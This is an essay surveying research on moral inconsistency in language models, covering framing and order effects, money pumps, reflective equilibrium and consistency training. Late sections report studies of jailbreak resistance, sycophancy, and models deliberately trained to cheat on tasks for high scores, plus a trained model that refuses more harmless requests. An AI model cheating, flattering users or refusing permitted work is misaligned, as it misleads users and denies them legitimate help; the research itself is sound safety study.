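*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that models are too decisive. Researchers from Penn State and Mozilla.ai presented the study in June 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. They had nine models choose between two patients who needed the only available kidney, using cases from earlier experiments that also provided people's answers for comparison.

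The first set had 14 pairs of patients, described by age, drinking habits and number of dependents. Each model answered the set 60 times. Among people, 17.31% of answers differed from the majority's choice. The eight models in this comparison departed from their own usual choice in 0.24% (Llama 3.3 70B) to 6.19% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) of answers.

These figures compare disagreement among many people with variation within one model, so they don't show that people are less decided than models. Each person might have given the same answers 60 times. Dickerson and colleagues reply that they are not treating a model as a population. They argue that if an institution keeps consulting one model, the spread of that model's answers is what matters. That makes the figures relevant to the worry about spreading one view, but they provide little evidence about hesitation.

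A better test of hesitation let respondents flip a coin instead of choosing. People used the coin across the whole range of scenarios, while the models very rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more than the other models but still much less than people. The researchers also replaced the coin with statements such as "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information". This changed how often some models declined to choose, but all of them still made a choice most of the time.

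It isn't clear that a model should match people here. In a Penn State news story about the study, Hosseini suggests that people may express indecision because they don't want to accept agency (Fetzer, 2026). If so, some people chose the coin flip because they were reluctant to be responsible for a death, rather than because they were unsure who should get the kidney. Models also aren't this decisive about everything. GPT-4o chose the "no preference" option for every pair of countries when Khan and colleagues offered it.

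Another set of comparisons showed a different kind of rigidity. The patients were young or old, drank rarely or heavily, and were healthy or had skin cancer in remission. Both DeepSeek models nearly always chose the younger patient, while Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash nearly always chose the lighter drinker. People also tended to put age first, but they might choose an older patient over a younger one who drank heavily and had skin cancer in remission.

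A strict order of priorities among moral rules is transitive, so it would score well on a test of transitivity. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following W. D. Ross, says it is implausible that one moral rule should always override another. For example, preventing harm usually matters more than keeping a promise, but not when the harm is slight and the promise is important.

Decisive models weren't always consistent. When Dickerson and colleagues described Patient B before Patient A, Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its preference in 36% of the scenarios. These reversals happened only where the patients had different numbers of dependents. A user could therefore get a firm recommendation for one patient, swap the descriptions, and get an equally firm one for the other.

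The researchers also tried to teach models to hesitate. They fine-tuned four open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people and tested them on other decisions by the same people. In the version that allowed coin flips, Qwen 3 14B's accuracy rose from 45% to 66%. The models began to choose coin flips, but they did not learn when people choose them. More than 60% of the models' coin flips came in cases where the person had picked a patient, and the models missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped.

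All the models in the study date from 2024 or 2025, and real hospitals must also consider medical compatibility and legal rules. Dickerson and colleagues recommend that systems used for such decisions show several plausible recommendations and how common each is, and record any refusal to decide so someone can review it. Both practices preserve disagreement without making the answer depend on how someone words the question.

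### Whether less bias means better decisions

In *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) question the whole effort to remove human biases from models. They argue against two common assumptions and do not report an experiment.

Dentella and colleagues dispute the assumption that cognitive biases only do harm. People prefer a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate, although the two are equally effective. Dentella and colleagues point out that logic isn't the only thing that shapes such a choice. A doctor may describe a treatment positively after considering the alternatives, which gives the patient some support in deciding. But then the patient can learn something from the doctor's choice of words, so the two descriptions don't convey quite the same information. When a user types both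 descriptions into a chatbot, no doctor has chosen the words, and it is hard to see the benefit of the chatbot preferring one.

The other assumption, that removing a bias leaves a neutral system, is mistaken. A self-driving car heading for three pedestrians might be able to turn and hit one instead. A bias towards inaction would keep it on course, but neither option is neutral. To correct the bias, a developer has to decide how much it matters morally that the car would cause one death rather than allow three. Dentella and colleagues conclude that developers who adjust such biases make models amplify worldviews that not everyone shares.

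This is a good argument about omission bias, because many people believe that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Dentella and colleagues also apply it to the yes-no bias, where it is much weaker. A bias towards the word "no" expresses no moral view, so a developer can remove it without favouring any worldview.

### Models as stand-ins for human subjects

A researcher who uses a model in place of human participants needs it to reproduce their inconsistencies. If people switch from a certain outcome to a gamble when a disease problem is described in terms of deaths instead of lives saved, the simulated participants should switch too, or the results will be wrong. The same model could reproduce this reversal in a simulation and avoid it when giving advice, just as a psychologist can predict a mistake without making it.

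Some researchers have suggested that models are already good enough for this purpose. Dillion and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's ratings. Schröder and colleagues suspected that the models were relying on familiar wording, so they took 30 of the scenarios and changed a few words in each to change the meaning a lot. In one, a person cuts off a local elder's beard to shame him, and the reworded version replaces "shame" with "shave". 374 Americans rated either the original scenarios or the reworded ones, and four models rated both, ten times each.

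| | Correlation with people, original wording | Correlation with people, new wording | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

People's average rating of cutting off the elder's beard rose from −2.94 to 0.48 when the purpose was to shave him, while GPT-4o mini's rating hardly changed, from −3.90 to −3.82. The model also rated campaigning for the release of *rightfully* convicted prisoners 3.81, while people rated it −1.35 on average. People disagreed widely about that campaign, with a standard deviation of 2.93, but the model's ten ratings had a standard deviation of only 0.07. So the model reproduced neither people's average judgment nor the extent of their disagreement. Centaur, a Llama model further trained on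 about 10 million human responses, did no better than the original Llama model.

Some of the reworded scenarios are absurd, such as closing a lift door on an elderly mosquito. People's average ratings of the new versions were also closer together, which tends to lower correlations. That can't explain why the models' own ratings changed so little. Newer models may well do better.

People were right to change their ratings in this experiment because the facts had changed, and the models changed theirs too little. A consistency test that counted every change after a small edit as an error would have given GPT-4o mini the best score. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether models reproduce people's real inconsistencies, such as order effects, but it shows that close agreement on familiar cases is a poor guide to how well a model will simulate people on new ones. Schröder and colleagues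 recommend checking models against human answers in every new application, which removes much of the saving from using a model.

### Leaving the decision to the wording

If a model has two conflicting values and no settled way to choose between them, its answer will depend on something else, possibly the user's wording. This happened to the man with the dishonest colleague, when the model talked about her poverty in one conversation and about honesty in the other.

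Someone who believes in genuine dilemmas could defend both of the chatbot's answers, since on that view each option may be wrong. But the chatbot still advised the user badly, because it gave him only one of the two reasons in each conversation. A model that preserved the conflict properly would mention both reasons each time, describe the choice as equally close, and make the same recommendation if it made one at all. The objection is therefore decisive against copying framing and order effects, but it doesn't count against keeping the conflict between loyalty and honesty.

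Preserving human moral inconsistency is harder when a model has to act instead of giving advice. A system that allocates a kidney has to choose one patient, however well it describes the conflict. If two patients have equally strong claims, a coin toss gives them equal chances, and everyone can see how the system made the choice. Choosing by the order in which the prompt describes the patients is just as arbitrary, but it gives an advantage to whoever writes the prompt.

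## The case for resolving human moral inconsistency

When a man asks a chatbot about a colleague who padded her expense claims, whether she loses her job may depend on how he words the question. She has no say in that wording, and she could fairly object if it decided the outcome when nothing about her conduct or circumstances had changed. Like cases should be treated alike, so the same case should get the same judgment however it is described.

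The principle that like cases should be treated alike doesn't determine what the treatment should be. A judge who gives one thief a year in prison and another five years for the same theft could remove the inconsistency by giving them both five. Applying the principle also requires knowing which cases are alike, which is easy with two wordings of one question but much harder with two trolley problems.

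Another argument is about trust. Ajayi and colleagues think that we can trust an agent only if its values are reasonable, meaning acceptable in a pluralistic society, and coherent, so that its choice in one situation is a guide to its choice in the next. Coherence matters most when an AI system faces situations that its training didn't cover. If its values are coherent, the way it handles expense fraud is some evidence of how it would handle a bribe.

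An agent can be predictable without being coherent in this sense. Claude Sonnet 4.5's habit of answering "no" was easy to predict, but that would not help someone who relied on the model to respond to reasons. Coherence can also make a bad agent worse, since a swindler with consistent aims is more dangerous than one who keeps changing his mind. Ajayi and colleagues accept this, which is why they also require reasonable values. It is less clear how coherent an agent must be for us to trust it. Most of us trust friends whose judgments about trolley problems would change with the order of the cases, because we expect them to reliably do things like keep promises.

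### The money pump

Inconsistent preferences can also leave an agent worse off by its own standards. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines an academic in 1955 who is offered a full professorship at $5,000 (A). She prefers it to an associate professorship at $5,500 (B), because the extra prestige is worth more to her than $500. For the same reason, she prefers B to an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). But the $1,000 difference in pay between A and C is enough to make her prefer C to A. The dean knows this and charges her $20 for each change of contract.

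| Trade | She gives up | She gets | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | $20 |
| 2 | C | B | $40 |
| 3 | B | A | $60 |

She is back at her first offer and $60 poorer, and given her preferences, the dean could start again.

She could protect herself by thinking ahead. If she knows the dean's plan, she can see that once she holds B she will pay to return to A. Accepting the second trade would therefore leave her back at A, $60 poorer. She prefers to keep C, so she stops after one trade, having paid $20 for a job she likes better than her original offer.

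Gustafsson answers by changing the order of the offers. The dean now begins by asking for $20 to leave her contract alone. If she refuses, he will offer her B in exchange for A at no charge, and if she refuses that too, he will offer her C. She knows she would accept C at the last step, so at the middle step she would in effect be choosing between B and C, and she would take B. Refusing to pay at the start therefore means ending up with B. She prefers A to B even when A costs $20, so she pays to keep the contract she already had.

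Gustafsson doesn't accept that she could escape the loss just by resolving to refuse every offer, because he assumes that only the options still open to an agent should guide its choice, whatever it planned earlier. He holds that a set of preferences is irrational if it would force someone into this loss in some possible situation, even one that never arises, so he doesn't claim that people often meet such deans.

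Moral judgments could lead to the same kind of loss. Suppose a model manages a village's aid budget and judges a clinic better than a school, a school better than a well, and a well better than a clinic. If each change of plan costs $1,000, three changes bring the model back to its first plan with $3,000 less to spend.

People's moral choices seem to contain few cycles, so this argument doesn't count against most human inconsistency. But people can be exploited in a similar way through framing effects. Someone who follows the usual pattern in the disease problem will pay to swap the gamble for a program that saves 200 of the 600 people. If that program is then described as one in which 400 people die, he will pay to swap it back for the gamble, so he has paid twice to end up where he started. He can avoid the loss by noticing that both descriptions are of the same program, which a consistent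 adviser would point out.

### Options that an agent doesn't rank

An agent can avoid cycles without ranking everything. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) disputes a common claim in AI safety that mathematical theorems show an agent will make choices that are bad by its own standards unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. Thornley examines the theorems cited for this claim and finds that none of them proves it. The best known, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, shows that an agent can be represented this way exactly when its preferences meet four conditions, including completeness (being able to compare any two options), but it includes nothing about losses.

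An agent with complete preferences either prefers one of two options or is indifferent between them. Thornley describes a third possibility, a preferential gap, and a way to tell it from indifference. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either pot if it gains an extra dollar, but someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar. The man in the expenses case might have such a gap between loyalty and honesty. If his firm offered his colleague a slightly kinder reference, that would make reporting her a little better without settling his choice.

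Gaps may also allow a money pump. Suppose a woman has the egg and a dollar. She swaps them for the album, since she doesn't prefer what she has, and then swaps the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar. But her preferences didn't require either trade, and Thornley suggests she could protect herself by never choosing an option worse than one she has already turned down. Under this policy, once she has given up the egg and the dollar, she keeps the album. As long as she can foresee the trades, the policy never requires her to act against a preference.

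Gustafsson agrees that this pump doesn't force anyone to go along with it, and adds that it is a poor way to make money, because the exploiter may just lose the album. But the policy makes her second choice depend on an option that is no longer open, which his principle about open options forbids. Thornley can reply that she loses nothing by basing her choice on the past, because she has no preference between the egg and the album.

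In the comments on Thornley's essay, a critic proves a theorem about an agent that always has a price for moving from one state of the world to another. If nobody can pump the agent for money, and it would pay to move from state A to B and from B to C, then it must require payment to move from C back to A. Thornley accepts the proof but says that it rules out only cycles. An agent that always has a price has no gaps in its preferences, so the theorem assumes completeness instead of proving it. They end up agreeing about the mathematics and disagreeing mainly about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake.

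The policy has an ethical drawback, because the offers an agent has already seen determine what it will accept later. Two agents with the same values could treat the same request differently because they met earlier choices in a different order. The policy also requires memory, and a chatbot that starts each conversation from scratch has no record of what it turned down. Still, the reply shows that a model can avoid exploitation without ranking loyalty against honesty.

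### Reflective equilibrium

The dominant method in moral philosophy for resolving conflicts among judgments is reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls set out in 1971. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as adjusting principles and judgments to each other in light of relevant arguments and theories.

A person begins with her considered judgments, the ones she makes when she is well informed and calm and has nothing to gain or lose. Rawls would also let her discard hesitant judgments, and Encyclopedia.com's *Reflective Equilibrium* adds unstable ones to those she may discard. She then looks for principles that account for the remaining judgments. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, she revises whichever seems less secure, and she continues until her principles and judgments fit together.

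Suppose the man in the expenses case thinks he should keep quiet about his colleague but would report a rich manager for the same offence. He tries the principle that people should report theft from their employer, but it fits only the second judgment. If he adds that the harm done by reporting also matters, the principle fits both. Then he remembers telling a friend to report a cleaner who had taken a small sum and badly needed the work. He can give up that advice, or find a difference between cash and expense claims that he is willing to defend.

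Philosophers call reflective equilibrium narrow if it only removes inconsistencies from the judgments a person started with. In wide reflective equilibrium, which Rawls favoured, the person also considers rival principles, the arguments for them and relevant findings from fields such as psychology. Even convictions as firm as opposition to racial discrimination are only "provisional fixed points", which means they remain open to revision.

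Critics object that resolving inconsistencies could produce moral beliefs that are coherent but false. A person who is certain that morality requires killing at random could build a tidy system around that belief. Defenders reply that one such person doesn't discredit the method, just as a creationist who follows scientific procedure and still reaches absurd conclusions doesn't discredit that procedure. This is a fair defence of the method for people in general, but a developer who applied it to a model would still need to check the model's initial judgments.

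### Three claims that can't all be true

The trolley cases show how much the method leaves open. Many people are inclined to accept all of these claims:

1. Diverting the trolley towards one person is permissible.
2. Pushing a man in front of it is not.
3. No morally relevant difference separates the two acts.

Any two of the three claims imply that the third is false. Dropping any one restores consistency, but consistency alone gives no reason to drop one rather than another.

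Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, works through a similar conflict with a computer model of the method. The program scores each combination of judgments and principles:

score = 0.55 × account + 0.35 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness

Account measures how well the principles fit the current judgments, systematicity is higher when fewer principles cover more cases, and faithfulness measures how close the current judgments are to the original ones. The program starts with the first two claims above and the judgment that a judge must not frame an innocent person to stop rioters from killing five hostages. It then evaluates the principle that someone must let five people die if saving them requires killing another person. That principle supports the verdicts on pushing and framing but contradicts the one on diverting. The program adds the principle and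 outputs the judgment that diverting the trolley is wrong.

A person who cared more about staying close to her original judgments might have rejected the principle instead. Freivogel chose these weights because they often led the program to a full equilibrium. That is a sensible reason in a simulation, but it doesn't make them the right weights for ethics.

Peter Singer would drop the second claim. He argues that our horror at pushing someone is an emotional response that evolved when people could kill only at close range, whereas diverting a trolley has been possible for only a century or two. He thinks it makes no moral difference whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago. This kind of argument debunks an intuition by explaining what causes it without assuming that the intuition is true.

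But learning what causes a verdict can discredit either one. In the experiments by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, the order of the cases affected judgments of diverting far more than judgments of pushing. If sensitivity to irrelevant factors discredits an intuition, we should give up the verdict on diverting before the verdict on pushing. Singer's argument also needs a moral premise, that close physical violence is no worse in itself than killing from a distance. Someone who rejects the third claim because she thinks close violence is worse won't accept that premise.

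Another approach is to keep the claims one is surest of. Suppose a woman gives three claims probabilities of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.6. These add up to 2.2, but at most two of the claims can be true, so they should add up to no more than 2. If she treated the claims as independent, she gave a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.378, to all three being true. She can rule out that possibility and rescale the probabilities of the other combinations to add up to 1. Her probability for the first claim then becomes (0.7 − 0.378) / (1 − 0.378), or about 0.52.

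Now suppose she had considered pushing first, and this had lowered her confidence in diverting from 0.7 to 0.5.

| Claim | Diverting first: before | After | Pushing first: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverting is permissible | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Pushing is not | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| No relevant difference | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

In the first case, the third claim becomes the least likely, so she should look for a difference between the acts. In the second, she should give up the view that diverting is permissible. She reasons equally carefully both times, but the order of the cases determines her conclusion.

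Relying on confidence can also keep a person from correcting his moral views. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone with far-right commitments who feels a faint attraction to equality and liberty. If he discards every judgment he holds hesitantly, he loses the ones that might have corrected him.

Someone could keep both verdicts by finding a principle that distinguishes the cases, usually the doctrine of double effect. But people may adopt a principle because it fits a difference in their verdicts that something else caused. Dropping a man through a trapdoor uses him as a means just as much as pushing him does, so which of these cases someone has judged shouldn't affect whether they endorse the doctrine. Yet among Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants without philosophy degrees, 60% endorsed it after judging a push and 50% after judging the trapdoor. The philosophers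 differed in the same direction (63% and 57%), although chance could explain that gap. Some people therefore seem to have used the doctrine to justify a reaction to physical contact.

### Whether the result depends on where reflection starts

If the order in which people see cases shapes the principles they accept, then reflective equilibrium can preserve an order effect by building a theory around it. The evidence that order shapes principles is mixed. The 2012 finding that order affected philosophers' views on double effect did not reappear in 2015. Non-philosophers in the 2015 study endorsed the doctrine more often if they saw pushing or dropping first (58%) than if they saw diverting first (51%), the opposite of what Schwitzgebel and Cushman had predicted. They had found the same result in 2012 and have no explanation for it.

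Rawls allowed that the starting judgments and the course of reflection might affect the outcome. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) shows how this could happen, using computer simulations in which groups of ten agents considered cases one at a time. When a principle clashed with an intuition, an agent could ignore the intuition, postpone the case, change the principle, or apply it more or less strictly. Every agent was certain to reach its own equilibrium, but ten agents that began with different principles reached nearly ten different equilibria. Agents often diverged even when they began with the same principle.

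The agents did well at reaching agreement only when they shared a starting principle, ways of handling clashes, a ranking of which features of a case mattered most, the proportion of cases about which they had intuitions, and the order of the cases. The design partly explains this. Unlike people using Rawls's method, the agents could never reconsider a case once they had accepted or rejected it, so early cases constrained everything that followed.

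Freivogel's program, which can revise earlier judgments, gave more encouraging results. He compared pairs of random starting points within the same set of logical relations. Among 2,444 pairs in which each starting point led to a single equilibrium, 648 (27%) reached the same one. A pair passes a looser test if its two sets of judgments can be combined without contradiction. The share of pairs that passed rose from 7% at the start to 31% at the end. In a separate experiment with nearly every possible starting point, the typical result was that 870 different sets of judgments led to just 22 equilibria.

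So reflection rules out many answers but doesn't select one. In every set of logical relations in that experiment, each statement appeared in at least one equilibrium and its negation in another. These statements had no moral content, and the simulated reasoners never talked to each other, so real disagreements might be easier or harder to resolve.

T. M. Scanlon suggests that people who reach different equilibria should find where their reasoning diverged and ask whose decision there was better. If two people disagree about diverting the trolley only because one of them thought about pushing first, neither can offer the order as a reason, and both should reopen the question. They could also use psychological research on order effects to correct for them. Knowing about the effect doesn't seem to be enough, since philosophers familiar with the research still showed it, but a model can work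 through the cases in both orders and see which conclusions hold in both.

### Reflecting from many starting points

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) makes the most ambitious proposal of this kind. He says a future superintelligent AI should aim at what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were and "had grown up farther together". If Fred asks for box A because he wants a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, then in this sense he wants box B.

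Yudkowsky argues that a conflict within a person can be resolved in favour of the person they would like to be. In his example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. His real motive is hatred, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to grow out of it. A less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the killing as part of what Fred really wants.

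Not every wish has such a clear extrapolation. Yudkowsky uses "spread" for how unpredictable the result is, "muddle" for self-contradiction, and "distance" for how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. A wish is muddled if, for example, someone wouldn't want a banana if he got one but would complain if he didn't. Where humanity's wishes diverge, Yudkowsky thinks the AI should leave options open. It shouldn't simply count votes, because a strong, clear wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. It should also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. If the wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, it should call a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess.

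Yudkowsky partly retreated from these rules in the same essay. He came to worry that requiring wide agreement for every change would lock in the programmers' first choices, so he moved the rules out of the core design. The core would only work out what procedure people would want, which might be quite different. He conceded that different initial definitions of volition may lead to different endpoints, each the best by its own standard. That didn't trouble him as long as people ended up somewhere good to live. But the outcome may still depend on the programmers' initial definition, much as it may depend on a person's first judgments for Rawls.

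In a later essay, *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky describes the task as superposing the possible reflective equilibria of the whole human species. A modest version would be to reflect from many starting points and keep only the conclusions that recur. Freivogel's results show that no conclusion recurs from every possible starting point, so this version would have to either use only starting points that people actually have or keep conclusions that recur in most cases.

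In the trolley problem, this approach would probably keep the verdict against pushing someone in front of the trolley, because people on average judge pushing to be bad whichever case they consider first. It would leave diverting the trolley unsettled, because the average verdict on that changes with the order of the cases. This result is reasonable, but a judgment that recurs can still be wrong. A prejudice that almost everyone shares would survive reflection from almost every starting point, unless the reflection included arguments strong enough to dislodge it.

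Yudkowsky is much more cautious about how people should help each other in everyday life. He thinks they shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree to, and that they should accept the friend's answer if he has heard the argument and still disagrees. A chatbot could follow the same rule by showing the man with the dishonest colleague that his two questions describe the same choice, then letting him decide what matters more.

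### Removing only the presentation effects

This suggests a middle position of removing presentation effects but leaving conflicts between values open. Even this can require a moral decision. A model that reverses itself in the disease problem could become consistent by always choosing the certain option or always choosing the gamble, and picking either policy means deciding how much risk to accept with other people's lives. An adviser can leave that decision to the user, but a system that has to pick a program must make it itself.

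It can also be hard to tell whether two cases differ only in presentation. People judge pushing a man to stop a trolley more harshly than dropping him through a trapdoor. Someone who thinks physical contact is morally irrelevant will see that gap as a distortion to remove, while someone who thinks personal violence is worse will see a correct response to the facts. A developer can't classify the gap without deciding whether physical contact matters morally. Omission bias raises the same problem.

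One practical test is to show people both versions of a case side by side and ask whether they would defend judging them differently. Hardly anyone would defend a verdict that depends on whether an option is labeled A or B. Answers about less obvious pairs will be harder to interpret. In one experiment, people reconsidered supposedly equivalent cases and left some of their inconsistencies in place. They may have missed the conflict or seen a difference that the researchers had not.

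## Whether more consistent models judge better

Removing presentation effects would make a model fairer to people like the colleague in the expenses case. The argument for doing so would be much stronger if the model's judgments also got better, but a model can be perfectly consistent and wrong. Suppose it agrees with both of these sentences:

- It is fine to pay a worker less because she is foreign.
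- Nothing is wrong with paying a worker less because she is foreign.

It has given the same judgment on the same case twice, and nearly everyone would reject that judgment.

Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no moral questions, each in two equivalent wordings, and contradicts itself on 20 of them. If every question has a right answer, one answer in each of those 20 pairs must be wrong. Training the model to be consistent would remove 20 errors if it always settled on the right answer, add 20 if it always settled on the wrong one, and leave the number unchanged on average if it settled at random. So consistency improves judgment only if something steers the model towards the better of its two answers.

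Using a model's most common answer can improve accuracy, but only if the model is usually right. Taking the majority of three independent answers raises accuracy from 60% to 65%, but lowers it from 40% to 35%.

### Rewarding good arguments

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) hoped that a model that argued better would also judge better. They worked with Gemma 4 4B, a small open model from Google. A larger Gemma model extracted 185 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels, including *Les Misérables*, and translated them into formal logic. A logic program then confirmed that in 156 of them a person could fulfil either of two duties but not both.

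For each dilemma, the small model wrote eight arguments from the standpoint of each of five ethical theories. It then compared every pair of arguments in both orders. If it preferred a different argument when the order changed, the comparison counted as a tie. Training rewarded the arguments that did best, so it targeted argument quality as the model itself judged it. Any change in the consistency of the model's verdicts was a by-product.

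The researchers then tested the model on 680 ambiguous dilemmas, 1,391 posts asking for advice, and 709 fables, none of which it had trained on. They compared training with putting four worked examples in the untrained model's prompt, which takes less compute. They chose these examples to suit each test.

| Measure | Before training | After training | Worked examples, no training |
|---|---|---|---|
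| Verdict changed when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Sided with whoever told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Accepted the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Answered indirectly | 25.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Picked the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | – |

Training halved the reversals and made the model much more direct, but none of the other measures clearly improved. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found that the model had learned a writing style with more "must" and "should" and less "because" and "though". They suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict will use the most readily available premises, those in the user's message.

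The measures of quality are open to question, however. A model counts as siding with the storyteller if it supports the narrator of the original post and also supports the other party when that person tells the story. That is itself an inconsistency, so the second row shows that one kind of consistency improved while another did not. Matching a fable to its accepted moral has a right answer, but it tests reading at least as much as moral judgment. The share of replies that accept the user's framing depends heavily on which model scores them. The table uses the small model's scores of its own replies. The share also rose when the larger Gemma model scored them, from 54.3% before training to 58.6% after.

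More importantly, none of these measures shows whether the model's verdicts improved when the reversals disappeared. The dilemmas in the first row were ambiguous, with no agreed answers to check the verdicts against. Even if those dilemmas had right answers, removing reversals from 7.7% of the pairs could have changed accuracy by only about 4 percentage points in either direction.

The worked examples show how easily a model can become consistent about order. Even four randomly chosen examples lowered reversals to 4.3%, but they left siding with the storyteller at 48.8% and raised acceptance of the user's framing to 81.4%. The deliberately chosen examples did much better on both, but with them the model called 32 of 587 clear-cut dilemmas irresolvable, compared with 5 without them. Only the small model scored the examples' effect on framing, so the size of that effect is uncertain.

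The gain in consistency didn't carry over to a closely related task either. When the trained model compared arguments written by people, its preference changed with the order of the arguments in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training. All these results come from one small model and one training run per set-up, although two variants of the training produced the same general pattern. The researchers never rewarded consistent verdicts, so their experiment doesn't show what would happen if a developer did.

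### Training for consistency directly

Because someone who rates one reply at a time can't spot a reversal, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should score related answers together. In one version of their proposal, training maximises this quantity:

score = L + λ × E[φ]

L measures the quality of individual answers against known answers or rewards. φ is 0 if a set of related answers is consistent and −1 if it isn't. E[φ] is the average of φ, and λ sets how much consistency counts. Without L, a model that answered "it depends" to everything would get a perfect score.

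L is the difficult part for moral questions, because known answers exist mainly where people already agree. On contested questions L would give little guidance, and training might settle on either side. The developer also has to decide which questions deserve the same answer. To reduce flattery, Pres and colleagues pair questions that mean the same thing but reveal different user preferences. Giving both questions the same answer makes sense for arithmetic, but a person's preferences are sometimes a good reason for different advice, for example when he asks how to spend his own savings.

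They would also train models to match their self-descriptions. If a model's self-description gives all nationalities equal value but its forced choices favour some of them, training could change either the choices or the description. Correcting the description would help auditors, but it wouldn't improve the choices.

The best evidence for this approach comes from problems that models can already answer correctly. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) had models answer plain factual questions, then trained them to give the same answers when the user suggested a wrong one. After training, the rate at which models resisted the wrong suggestion rose from 67.8% to 79.5% for Gemma 3 27B and from 86.0% to 89.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Accuracy on plain questions changed by between −1.2 and +1.8 points across the five models tested, so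 the training helped models keep their correct answers but taught them little.

Irpan and colleagues used the same method against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. On one test, the share of attacks that worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 67.8% to 2.9%. But the model also refused more harmless requests that look harmful. On one set of these, the share it answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1%. They expect that adding examples of harmless requests to the training would fix this.

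For the jailbreak training, they kept only the harmful requests that the model refused when asked plainly. They warn that without this filter, the method could make a model consistently unsafe. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested that danger on 108 models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. Some cheated on tasks to get a high score, some had picked up broadly harmful tendencies from a narrow set of bad examples, and some confirmed users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems. Others relied on misleading patterns in restaurant reviews, and consistency training had no systematic effect on those models.

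Across seven training methods, cheating fell in 63% of runs and the broadly harmful tendencies fell in 72%, but flattery fell in only 25%. With the two methods that Irpan and colleagues had used, cheating dropped by about 50 percentage points, while flattery rose by 10.0 points with one method, which could be due to chance, and by 18.8 with the other. Africa and Mani think their results differ from Irpan and colleagues' because their models already flattered users in response to plain prompts, so the answers used as training targets contained flattery too. In Llama 3.1 models that had been through ordinary post-training, flattery hardly changed.

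Their explanation is that pressure towards consistency tends to weaken faults that appear erratically and strengthen those that appear every time. This is probably right about flattery, which didn't rise when they trained models on the models' own replies without selecting for consistency. But cheating still fell by 7.1 points under that training, so consistency can't explain all of the improvement in cheating.

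If the explanation also applies to moral judgments, consistency training might remove a prejudice that a model shows only with some wordings of a question, but would preserve or strengthen one that it shows with every wording.

### Anchoring judgments to values

Another approach is to tie a model's judgments to a set of values. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Framing Matters* with three small, older models, using questions about moral dilemmas, medical triage, court cases and conflicting personal obligations. They reworded the questions to evoke different values, stress short-term or long-term consequences, or describe an option more vividly.

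Their method, VALIGN, has three parts. The researchers prompt the model to step back from urgency and emotional pull and let its core values guide it. While the model reads the question, software adds to its internal activations a direction that the researchers recorded by asking the model which values it relies on. The software then removes the directions that shifted most when the researchers varied the time frame or the vividness.

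VALIGN reduced the rate at which rewording reversed a decision from 28.6% to 13.2% in Llama 3.1 8B, from 21.9% to 18.2% in Mistral 7B and from 32.3% to 21.1% in Qwen 2.5 7B. Simply telling the models to be objective raised the rate to just over 50% in all three, about what choosing at random between two options would produce.

Hwang and colleagues also checked accuracy in two of the four areas, using the answer keys of existing tests. For triage, VALIGN raised accuracy on the reworded questions by 0.2 to 8.2 points, but final scores were only 45.8% to 54.2%, still about what someone would get by guessing between two patients. For conflicting obligations, Qwen improved under every kind of rewording, by up to 16.5 points. Mistral lost 18.8 points on questions reworded to evoke particular values and barely changed on the others. Llama lost 4.9 to 14.3 points, although its consistency had improved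 the most.

Some of the rewordings may also have given the models a reason to change their answers. In the time-frame version, one option's consequences are immediate and the other's are months away, which would matter to anyone deciding which patient to treat first. A model that stops responding to that difference becomes more consistent on this test, but its judgments don't necessarily improve.

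Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to match a simulated citizens' assembly, so the values came from outside the model. Its political bias fell, but whether its judgments improved depends on how much authority one gives to a representative group, and this one contained no real people. The assembly's values might also be incoherent, since majority votes can produce cyclical preferences.

### Coherence and safety

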